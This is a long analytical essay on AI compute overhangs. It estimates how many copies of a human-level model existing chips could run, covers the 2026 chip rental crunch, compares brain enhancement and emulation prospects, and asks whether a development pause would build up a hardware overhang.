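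Forethought replies that better software also makes experiments need less computing power, and that AI researchers could design them more carefully and stop the unpromising ones early. Small experiments can also be informative. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. In interviews for AI 2027, researchers guessed that they would progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power.

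These replies are less convincing for the most important advances, which have tended to need large experiments. They work better for improvements that reduce the computing power needed to run an existing model, because researchers can test many of these on the finished model. Such improvements are also enough to create an inference overhang.

Training time is another limit. The largest training runs can take three months or more, and a new generation of AI can't help with research until its training ends. Forethought suggests that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs. With a 30-fold gain, they could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still train with ten times as much effective computing power.

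Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows mathematically that the time between generations of AI limits how fast self-improvement can grow. Suppose each improvement leads to R times as much further improvement in the next generation, after allowing for the growing difficulty of research. The process amplifies itself if R is above 1, but its exponential growth rate can't exceed ln(R)/T, where T is the time between generations. If R is 2 and a generation takes six months, the effect of an improvement can at best double every six months, however fast the AIs think. Running extra copies of a finished model doesn't require a new generation, so a laboratory with spare chips could start within days.

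## How many copies existing hardware could run

If a laboratory finished a human-level model today that cost about as much to run as current models, the laboratory could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies within days, and perhaps millions. This is an inference overhang in AI Impacts' sense, although few of the chips are idle. Rental prices for AI chips, even old ones, rose during 2026, so the copies would have to displace work that someone already pays for.

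### Why a training cluster can run so many copies

During training, a cluster gets through trillions of tokens in a few months by processing huge numbers of them at once. A single copy of the finished model writes its tokens one after another, so it uses computation far more slowly. The number of copies that would use computation as fast as training did is

N = C / (c × s × t),

where C is the training compute, c is the FLOP needed to write one token, s is the number of tokens each copy writes per second, and t is the length of the training run in seconds.

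By AI 2027's estimate, a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP takes 100,000 H100s about four months, or 10^7 seconds. The same forecast guesses that OpenAI's Orion model had the equivalent of 2 trillion adjustable numbers, or parameters. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, which comes to 4 × 10^12 FLOP per token for Orion. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the slowest speed that users find acceptable at roughly 35 tokens a second. With these figures,

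N = 3 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^12 × 35 × 10^7) ≈ 200,000 copies.

This estimate is probably too high for a model of that size, because chips usually reach a smaller share of their peak speed when running a model than when training one. The training figures imply that the H100s reached about 30%. For running models, Epoch assumes 5% to 30%. At 10%, the cluster could run about 70,000 copies.

The same hardware could run more copies of a smaller model. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the same 100,000 H100s could run between about 500,000 and 3 million copies of it. Each copy would write about four times as fast as a person thinks.

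Copies can share hardware efficiently because they all use the same parameters, the numbers learned in training. Epoch gives the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. For each token, the rack has to read about 500 gigabytes of parameters from memory, which takes 0.87 milliseconds at peak speed, but one read serves all users. Reading the record of each user's 8,000-token conversation adds about half a microsecond. Writing the next token for 100 users therefore takes only about 6% longer than writing it for one.

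The benefit continues up to about 870 users per rack. Beyond that, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, so extra users slow everyone down. If each conversation is 25,000 tokens long, the limit falls to about 130.

The earlier estimate of 1,250 copies of GPT-4 did not account for this sharing, because it allowed only one copy for every eight GPUs. It may also have assumed too small a cluster. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 GPUs.

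A developer might not give the whole cluster to the copies. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI also needed chips for its customers and its experiments, and You thought that tying up half of its GPUs for three months would be "pretty irresponsible". The same competing needs would limit how many chips a laboratory could spare for copies of a new model.

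### Epoch AI's digital workers

A copy that writes quickly may still get little done. Epoch AI tried to account for this by estimating how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run with GPT-5 around September 2025. A digital worker is the amount of AI output that matches one person's working day, counting only tasks the AI can do.

Epoch first estimated how many tokens GPT-5 produced each day. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models, enough for roughly 10^25 FLOP a day. At GPT-5's compute per token, that gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Epoch multiplied about 4 billion daily ChatGPT messages by 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for business customers, which gives 20 trillion. Its final median estimate was 19 trillion.

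It is harder to estimate how many tokens equal a day's work. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would equal a day's work by about 80 million people, but only if a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, has measured more directly how many tokens a model uses to do a person's work on software tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, while a person thinks through only about 30,000 tokens in that time. At GPT-5's rate, eight hours of human work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 2.4 to 24 million workers.

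| Method | Needed for one worker per day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| METR's software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Epoch's combined estimate | Between the two | 7 million |
| Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s, day and night | 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP | About 116,000 |

Epoch's median estimate is 7 million copies, with a 90% range of 400,000 to 300 million. Even the low end would be about 40 times the roughly 10,000 people who then worked at the leading AI laboratories, and the median is more than three times the workforce of the world's largest employer.

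The last row uses the same chips but assumes that each worker needs as much computing power as a brain, 10^15 FLOP/s. GPT-5 writes at the speed of human thought when it produces about eight tokens a second. At 3 × 10^11 FLOP per token, that takes 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 400 times less than the brain figure. Estimates based on tokens can therefore be hundreds of times higher than estimates based on the brain's computing power.

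Epoch's preferred estimate of 7 million is only 60 times the brain-based count of 116,000, although Epoch describes the brain-based count as about 500 times smaller than its own. Part of the 60-fold gap arises because the brain-based count is for workers who think around the clock. With eight-hour days, the same chips would supply about 350,000 brain-equivalent workers, 20 times fewer than 7 million.

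Epoch's estimate implies that a digital worker needs about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s during working hours. This is within Carlsmith's range for the brain, but it is poor evidence about how much computing power the brain needs, because GPT-5 couldn't do everything a brain does.

OpenAI has added a lot of hardware since then. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents by December 2025 and used roughly half of its computing power that year to run models. If its total quadruples in 2026, as Epoch thought likely in May, OpenAI could run about 50 million GPT-5-level workers by the end of the year. In practice, it uses much of the new capacity to run more demanding models.

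### A 2025 forecast of a million fast copies

In April 2025, AI 2027 forecast that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI. Each would think 50 times as fast as a person, and together they would use about a million H100-equivalents, or 6% of the company's computing power. The forecast's quarterly figures are lower, with an average of 600,000 copies in the last three months of 2027.

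A million copies producing 500 words a second would produce as many words in a day as 240 million of Epoch's eight-hour workers. That is 34 times Epoch's 7 million, on about twice as much hardware. Most of the difference comes from counting each word as a word of human thought. Under the same assumption, Epoch counts 80 million workers, or 170 per H100-equivalent, compared with 240 in the forecast.

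The forecast also depends on hardware and software that didn't exist when it was published. In the forecast, the company would have 15 million H100-equivalents and design its own chips for running models, each with as much memory bandwidth as 200 H100s. Its best model would shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming far more intelligent. The amount of hardware is roughly on track. The forecast has the leading company averaging 4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about what OpenAI would average if it quadrupled its total over the year. The prediction that a superintelligent model could be smaller than its predecessors is much more speculative.

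AI 2027 also shows how much output a company would give up for speed. It considers 1,000 of the special chips running a model with 10 trillion parameters:

| Arrangement | Copies | Tokens per second for each copy | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many copies as memory allows | 440,000 | 45 | 20 million |
| Fast copies, each group of 10 chips serving 10 | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

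Making each copy 30 times faster cuts the number of copies by a factor of 440, so the chips produce only about 7% as much text. Output falls because each reading of the parameters serves only 10 copies instead of 440. It is therefore hard to get both fifty-fold speed and a million copies, and the forecast relies on the smaller model to do so.

### The crunch of 2026

Newman argued in May 2026 that a compute crunch had replaced a compute overhang. By spring 2026, demand was growing faster than the supply of chips. Rents for four-year-old H100s had been falling, as expected for ageing equipment, but then began to rise sharply. AI companies, especially Anthropic, tightened usage limits or started charging by use instead of charging a flat rate.

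Newman attributes the crunch mainly to agents, programs that use a model to work through a long task by themselves. An agent can run for hours on one request. Software engineers often run several agents at once and can use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year.

Rents kept rising after Newman wrote. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that between January and October they rose 160% for the H200, 120% for the newer B200 and 35% for the H100. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual transactions put an H100 at $2.74 an hour in mid-October. At that rate, a year's rent is $24,000, close to the price of the chip.

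Estimates of how many tokens the world could produce give a less clear picture. Epoch's analysis of the crunch considers all the Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, running Kimi K2.6. This model is about as capable as GPT-5. The result depends mostly on how much text the model has to take in before it writes:

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Output tokens per second | Copies at 35 tokens per second |
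|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

Epoch estimates that people might want 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second at current prices. It gets the low figure by assuming that every software engineer who uses AI daily uses as much as Meta's employees do, and the high figure by assuming that each uses as much as Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers, $300 a day. The high figure is a generous guess, since few engineers have a budget that large.

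The chips had plenty of capacity for short requests. They could even have handled all the tokens that AI companies were processing worldwide, about 5 billion a second, including the text that models read. But if every request had 128,000 tokens of input, as an agent with a very long record might, demand at the top of the range would be eight times the supply.

Epoch expects supply to grow about 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold, so the ratio of supply to demand would fall by a factor of about three each year. With medium-length requests, demand would overtake supply in less than five months if demand started at the top of Epoch's range, and in about three years if it started at the bottom. The rise in rents fits the earlier date better. Better software complicates the comparison because it lets smaller models do the same work but also makes AI useful for more jobs.

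### Chips that the leading laboratories don't use

The crunch rules out a large pool of idle chips, but a new AI could still take over chips from less valuable uses. Many of those chips are outside the leading laboratories. Epoch's estimates for December 2025 are:

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
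| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five laboratories together used about 6.1 million chips, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably operating. This estimate assumes that new chips take three months to enter service, but nobody knows exactly how long they take, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the delay is six months, only about 12 million chips were operating and the laboratories used half of them.

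A laboratory may not control the chips its parent company owns. Google rents out much of its hardware, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), and Meta uses a large share of its own to choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram. Smaller AI companies and researchers in fields such as biology and robotics use other chips.

This reserve is large but limited. If OpenAI had obtained every AI chip operating at the end of 2025, it would have had nine times as many chips. The five laboratories together would have had 2.6 times as many. Either increase would matter less than the uncertainty about how much computing power one human-level copy would need.

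The reserve is probably also shrinking. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their hardware each year while the world's total triples, they will have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. According to Epoch's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing was still growing fourfold a year in late 2026, while OpenAI's was growing threefold.

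Long contracts tie up many of the remaining chips, but a buyer with enough money can still get some quickly, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. The company agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for that site's roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of Colossus 2.

A human-level AI could justify much higher rents. Epoch puts an hour of a software engineer's time at $50 to $100. If one H100 could run just one AI that fully replaced the engineer, its user could pay 18 times the October rent and still spend no more than $50 an hour. Competition for chips would then push rents up and make many existing uses unaffordable. Using the overhang would therefore be expensive and disruptive, but the high rents of 2026 wouldn't prevent it.

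### More agents from each chip

The number of copies can also grow without any extra computing power. In the year to mid-2026, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold on Epoch AI's index (90% range 4.2 to 5.1), while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents.

Most of the gain came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that they supplied about 73% of agent capacity but only half of peak computing power. Blackwell's larger memory helps a great deal in Epoch's standard task, where an agent already has a record of 262,000 tokens and processes about 1,000 new ones per request. Growth will probably slow, because the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, while the total grew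 4.6-fold.

These figures come from a model of the hardware, but direct measurements also exist. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded coding-agent sessions, adding more until the system can't maintain the required speed. The sessions run for up to 200 turns, and requests average about 27,000 input tokens.

Nvidia reported that each GB300 ran 57.5 DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents at once at 30 tokens a second. This is close to the 50 copies per chip implied by Epoch's estimate for requests of 25,000 tokens. Nvidia had sold 1.5 million GB300s by the end of 2025. If they all performed as well as in the test, they could run 86 million such agents at once.

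An H200 ran 1.4 agents in the same test, so the GB300 ran 41 times as many. Epoch's model gives a factor of 8. The test probably exaggerates the difference, because Nvidia's engineers tuned the software for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself and warned that its setup might have more room for improvement. Software for running DeepSeek-V4-Pro was improving almost daily when the results came out. Some of the chips' capacity to run extra copies was therefore an algorithmic overhang, which engineers were using up as they tuned the software.

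### What the copies can and can't replace

Epoch's count of fifty million digital workers covers only tasks that AI can already do, so they couldn't do the jobs of fifty million people. Extra copies don't help with other tasks. On the tasks AI can do, copies can be very cheap. Epoch estimates that an hour's worth of debugging by a software engineer costs $50 to $100, while GPT-5 could do the same work for $1 to $10.

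AI agents are much better at some parts of a job than at others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents could complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that take four to eight. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for running models. A company that replaced its whole research team with copies of these agents would monitor training runs well but be seriously short of working code.

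Agents succeed less often at work that has to satisfy a client. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges found the work of the best agent, Claude Fable 5, at least as good as a paid professional's in 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test first appeared. In November 2026 Epoch tried six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

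Running more copies can make up for some failures. If an agent succeeds on 46% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, at least one of five will succeed 95% of the time. But identical copies tend to share weaknesses, so their attempts aren't independent. Someone also has to recognise which attempt is right, which is easy for a program with good tests and much harder for a research plan or an architect's drawing.

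OpenAI's use of agents suggests how far the counts overstate the practical effect. In October its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. At Epoch's GPT-5 prices, that would buy the equivalent of 240 to 2,400 hours of human work, or a day's work by 30 to 300 people. OpenAI's newer models may cost more per task, and some of the spending goes on failed attempts. But when the researchers were asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff, and OpenAI still describes people as central to its research.

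## Whether human minds can share in the growth of hardware

People could also improve their brains or run a human mind on a computer, which the comparison between computers and brains leaves out. The biological improvements known so far are much too small and slow to keep up with hardware. An emulated mind could keep up, but nobody yet knows how to build one, and more computing power won't change that.

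### Enhancing the biological brain

A larger brain would run into several limits. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. An adult brain ten times its present size, using energy at the same rate per gram, would need 200 watts, twice what the whole body uses now. It would also be about 2.2 times as wide, so signals would take more than twice as long to cross it. The tenfold increase would match only six years of hardware progress at the recent rate of 49% a year. Natural selection needs many generations to make large changes, but in one 25-year generation, hardware improving at that rate would offer more than 20,000 times as much computing power for the same price.

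In a 2018 review of earlier studies, the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found that each extra year of schooling raises IQ by one to five points. IQ scores compare people with one another, so these points can't be converted into FLOP/s, but a gain of 15 would move an average person above about 84% of the population. People can't keep making such gains every year for life, whereas chipmakers have so far kept improving their chips.

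Genetic selection would work more slowly. Parents using in vitro fertilisation can choose among embryos by their genes. In 2014 Shulman and Bostrom estimated that picking the best of ten embryos could add about 12 IQ points if genetic predictors became very good. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the predictors of 2019. The child would need two decades to grow up, during which hardware would improve almost 3,000-fold.

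Brain implants have mostly restored lost abilities. In 2023 an implant let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly produce 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. An implant could also connect a healthy brain to a fast computer, but the person would still have to understand the results at the speed of neurons.

Lab-grown tissue is at an earlier stage. *Scientists Created Mice With Half-Human Brains* (Hashemi, 2026) describes mice with a cortex grown from human-derived cells. The researchers wanted a better way to study brain disease. Their work doesn't show that extra tissue would make a healthy adult more intelligent. The tissue would also need room inside the skull.

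People already benefit from better hardware, mainly through tools. A researcher with AI agents can do far more than one with a notebook. But the improvement is in the agents. As everything else gets faster, the researcher's own reading and judgement take up a growing share of the time.

### What an emulation needs

Brain emulation would let a human mind run on hardware that keeps improving. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, distinguish it from simulation, which only has to reproduce a system's outward behaviour, while an emulation also has to reproduce the internal processes that cause it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably invent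 one. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

Emulation has three requirements:

- **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them through a microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so the images must be extremely sharp.
- **Interpretation.** Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds its synapses and estimates how strongly they act. A fibre one millimetre long can cross 50,000 images, and a single mistake can attach it to the wrong cell.
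- **Computation.** A computer has to store the resulting model and run it, along with a simulated body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the body and surroundings to need little computing power compared with the brain.

Brain emulation is attractive because researchers wouldn't have to understand intelligence. They would need to know how the brain's parts behave and connect, and the abilities of the whole should follow. This works only if processes below some level of detail don't matter individually. If there is no such level above single molecules, emulation is probably hopeless.

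Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing requirements for each possible level. They also forecast when $1 million would buy enough processing power. The earlier date is based on trends in supercomputers and the later one on trends in ordinary computers. The last column applies the recent doubling time of 1.7 years to prices at the end of 2025, when $1 million bought about 9 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

| What the model represents | Memory (terabytes) | FLOP/s | 2008 forecast | At recent prices |
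|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | 2008–2023 | Before 2016 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019–2042 | About 2032 |
| Electrical activity in each part of a cell | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033–2068 | About 2054 |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10^6 | 10^25 | 2044–2087 | About 2071 |
| Individual molecules | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2111–2201 | Too distant to project |

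Participants at their workshop favoured the levels in the second to fourth rows.

Memory is a bigger obstacle than the dates suggest. A model of individual neurons would need the computing power of 1,000 H100s but the memory of 100,000 H100s. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that even a fairly simple model of a mouse brain needs about 10^14 FLOP/s, which one modern chip can supply, and one to two terabytes of memory, which would take at least four chips. They also compare Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 with El Capitan, an American supercomputer from two decades later. El Capitan is about 42,400 times as fast but has only 540 times as much memory.

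### The maps so far

Researchers have mapped whole brains only in very small animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Best map of the connections |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a worm | 302 | Whole nervous system, 1986 |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the female brain | Whole female brain, 2024, and male brain and nerve cord, 2026 |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, or less than a millionth of the brain |

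The male fly map, published in September 2026, covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. In the human sample, people had fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 cells when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote.

The largest complete neural map grew about 460-fold in 38 years, from the worm to the female fly. Computing power per dollar grows roughly 500,000-fold in that time if it doubles every two years. A map of the human brain would have to be another 600,000 times larger than the fly map.

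The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen quickly, from about $16,500 for the worm to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by Schons published by Asimov Press, argues that a mouse brain could now be mapped in about five years for $100 million. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that this would take up to 17 years and at least $7 billion, mostly to pay people to correct the software's tracing errors.

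Schons bases the lower figure on three advances: swelling the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can image it, colouring neurons so that they are easier to tell apart, and tracing them more accurately with AI. At $1.40 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost about $120 billion, and probably more because human neurons are larger. That is less than some technology companies now spend on data centres in a year. But Schons's figure is a projection, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain at that price.

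Scanning takes time as well as money. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes would need about four years to image a mouse brain. A human brain is roughly 2,400 times as large, so imaging one in the same time would take about 48,000 microscopes.

### Simulations without a real brain's wiring

Supercomputers can already run models with as many neurons as a human brain. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 GPUs, 120 times slower than real time. In *CerebroSim* (2026), Feng, Lyu and colleagues simulated the same number of neurons with twice as many synapses, 100 trillion. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes an earlier simulation of 1.86 billion neurons on Japan's K computer, which took 41 minutes to simulate one second.

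Neither of the human-sized models copies anyone's brain. The Fudan team worked out the wiring from an MRI scan of a researcher's brain, but the scan was far too coarse to show single cells. Feng and colleagues also started from MRI data, then drew the individual connections and their strengths at random, within statistical limits. This let them save memory by regenerating connections when needed instead of storing them, much as Izhikevich had done. In a smaller test, regenerating connections and using a more compact index together cut memory use to about a fifth. An emulation couldn't regenerate its connections this way, because a person's memories are presumably stored in the particular connections that the random numbers replace.

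Feng and colleagues' program also ran at only about 1% of the supercomputer's peak speed. Spikes produce many tiny messages at irregular times, and the average message would use less than 5% of a network link's capacity. This pattern is a poor fit for AI chips, which are designed to multiply blocks of numbers, so much of the recent progress in hardware is of little use for this kind of simulation.

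More detailed models are much smaller. In 2025 an American and Japanese team simulated a mouse cortex with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses on Fugaku, another Japanese supercomputer. The simulation used roughly 3,000 times as much computing power per neuron as that of Feng and colleagues. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the project, told SciTechDaily that the work gave the team confidence that much larger models were achievable. The model was built from several collections of data to represent a typical mouse, and was not a copy of one animal.

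The fruit fly is the best test of what a model built from a real brain's wiring can do. A 2024 model from Berkeley used the complete wiring map of a female fly's brain. When researchers activated its simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the activity that spread through the network matched recordings from living flies reasonably well. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), this model can't form memories because its connections never change.

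### The missing data

The fly models suggest that wiring explains a good deal of behaviour, but a wiring map leaves out much of what an emulation needs. Two synapses can look alike and act differently, depending on the molecules in them and the state of the cell. Recording more activity isn't enough to determine these properties either, because many combinations of them can produce the same activity.

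*Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) proposes training an AI to predict how a synapse or cell behaves from detailed images of it. The training requires measurements of structure and behaviour from the same pieces of tissue, across hundreds of types of synapse and cell, and no such collection exists. The paper compares the problem to predicting protein shapes, which DeepMind's AlphaFold could learn to do because biologists had already built a large, standardised collection of known shapes.

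Experiments on mouse cortex give some reason for optimism, because they have shown that a synapse's size reliably indicates its strength. Kording and colleagues also point out that researchers need to measure only examples of each type of component, not every neuron in a human brain. They suggest trying the method first on the retina, where scientists can control the incoming light and record the outgoing spikes. If it fails there, it is unlikely to work on the rest of the brain.

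Measurements of living brains improve slowly. The amount of data from electrical recordings grows 10% a year, doubling about every seven years. Optical methods have advanced faster and can now follow about a million neurons in a mouse, but they usually miss individual spikes. No one has recorded every spike from even 90% of the neurons in any animal. Living tissue scatters light and overheats, so researchers can't simply use more microscopes, as they can with dead tissue.

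Learning is an even larger gap. Feng and colleagues left out changes in synapses because biologists don't know enough to set the rules for those changes across a whole brain. An emulation without those rules might have a person's old memories but couldn't form new ones, so it would do poorly at work, especially in science.

Faster hardware has helped designed AI much more than brain emulation. Developers can use computing power and text to train a working AI, but an emulation has to match a particular brain, and computing power can't recover facts about that brain that nobody has measured. Designed AI also earns money while it is still imperfect, which pays for more chips. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

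Forecasts reflect these difficulties. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) found a significant chance of emulation before 2064 if it is possible at all. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) considers a coarse copy of a mouse brain feasible within five years and a primate version within ten, but neither would necessarily preserve an individual's memories. Schons expects human emulation in the next few decades. Stanford University plans to spend five years collecting data to train a digital twin of the human brain, though The Transmitter reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. Such a model could predict brain activity well and still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

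### Would emulations arrive into an overhang?

In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg suggested emulation as a way to avoid a late, sudden breakthrough in AI. If researchers worked hard on scanning and neuroscience, they might have everything they needed for emulation except a powerful enough computer. Emulations would then be expensive at first and become common only as hardware improved. But if neuroscience lagged while computers kept improving, there would also be a hardware overhang when emulations arrived.

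Which of these would happen today depends on the level of detail. Suppose the world has 50 million H100-equivalents, as projected for the end of 2026, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, these chips could run the following numbers of emulations at human speed:

| What the model represents | Limit from arithmetic | Limit from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 50,000 | 500 |
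| Electrical activity in each part of a cell | 5 | 400 |
| Concentrations of small molecules | None | 4 |

The lower limit applies in each row, so an emulation finished now would probably be scarce and expensive, as Sandberg hoped. But the memory figures are uncertain. A model with 10^14 synapses and one byte for each would need one-eightieth of the memory the first row assumes, so the chips could hold 40,000 emulations.

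If the recent rate of improvement continued for 20 years, the same money would buy about 3,000 times as much arithmetic. The limit of five emulations in the second row would rise to about 15,000, if memory and networks kept up. Each could start with the skills of the adult whose brain it copied, so an employer could have thousands of experienced engineers without training any of them.

Extra hardware could also make emulations faster. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that doubling an emulation's speed roughly doubles the computing power it needs but hardly changes the memory. In the first row, the computing power left over once the memory is full could in principle run all 500 emulations at 100 times human speed, but slow communication between chips makes this unlikely on present machines.

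An emulation overhang should be easier to see coming than one from a new AI algorithm. Sandberg and Bostrom expected researchers to emulate worms, insects and mice before people. A mouse emulation that remembered what the original mouse had been trained to do would be a strong warning that human emulation needed only larger scans and computers. But if researchers achieved this while hardware was plentiful, investors might fund a rapid move to human brains.

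### Brain research could help designed AI first

Trying to emulate the brain might speed up designed AI instead. Researchers can't build a useful emulation without learning the rules by which synapses change with experience, and AI designers could use those rules without scanning anyone's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom expected emulation to require a broad understanding of the brain's low-level processes, so their point that it needs little understanding of the whole brain only partly answers this concern.

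Sandberg recognised this possibility in 2010 and thought it would be relatively good, because an AI that arrived early would still be short of hardware. He thought emulations would be easier to keep safe than designed AI, but that an early AI would at least give people more time to work on safety.

That argument is weaker in 2026. If brain research revealed Byrnes's hypothetical algorithm tomorrow, and one gaming card could run it, the world's AI chips could do enough arithmetic for about 600 million copies, so the insight would no longer be early in Sandberg's sense.

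Designed AI has also so far advanced without detailed knowledge of the brain, and it now helps neuroscientists more visibly than they help it. AI traces neurons in brain scans, and Claude wrote some of the code for *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), a simulation based on the fly's wiring. AI may eventually solve the remaining problems of emulation, but if it does so only after reaching human level, emulation will come too late to make the arrival of human-level AI more gradual.

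## Whether a pause would build up an overhang

Governments could also make the software late on purpose, by pausing AI development while chipmakers carry on. Opponents of a pause argue that AI would improve very fast once it ended, and that steady progress would have been safer. Their argument has four premises:

1. Hardware keeps improving and accumulating during the pause.
2. The pause later ends, suddenly and completely.
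3. Developers can then scale up at once and largely catch up with the old trend.
4. Catching up quickly is more dangerous than steady progress.

Heninger doubts the conclusion but explains why it worries people. Safety researchers would have less time to study each new generation of models. The public would get used to one level of ability during the pause, then meet several higher ones in quick succession. Anyone who expects this might prefer no pause, so that a shortage of computing power keeps progress smooth. Some opponents of a pause add that fear of the jump could lead governments to extend it repeatedly.

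According to If Anyone Builds It, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman used a related argument in 2023 to justify advancing as fast as possible. The argument was that if the most capable AIs always need a large share of the world's chips, no single breakthrough can suddenly make it possible to run thousands of fast copies. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a hollow excuse, because Altman then rushed to build far more computing hardware.

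Their charge counts more against Altman's consistency than against the argument itself. Still, someone who wants a small overhang should want fewer chips, since every chip bought to train today's models could also be used to run a better algorithm later. Rapid AI progress has drawn a great deal of money into chip production, so racing ahead may add to the surplus it was supposed to use up.

### Looking for a precedent

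Heninger searched the history of technology for cases in which progress stopped for outside reasons, an important input kept improving, and progress then caught up. He looked at several hundred graphs from the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly record a technology's cost and output over time, and from 21 case studies of technological progress. Whenever a graph showed growth, a pause and a rapid return to the old trend, he tried to find out why. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed.

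Heninger found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, where progress stopped in 1939 because the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Drivers set new records from 1947, but speeds didn't rise much until 1963. Meanwhile engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get the engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car took the record in 1963, and speeds climbed very quickly for two years. They didn't quite reach the trend of 1920 to 1940, and then progress stopped again. Heninger suspects that if the record had mattered more, somebody would have put a jet engine in a car sooner.

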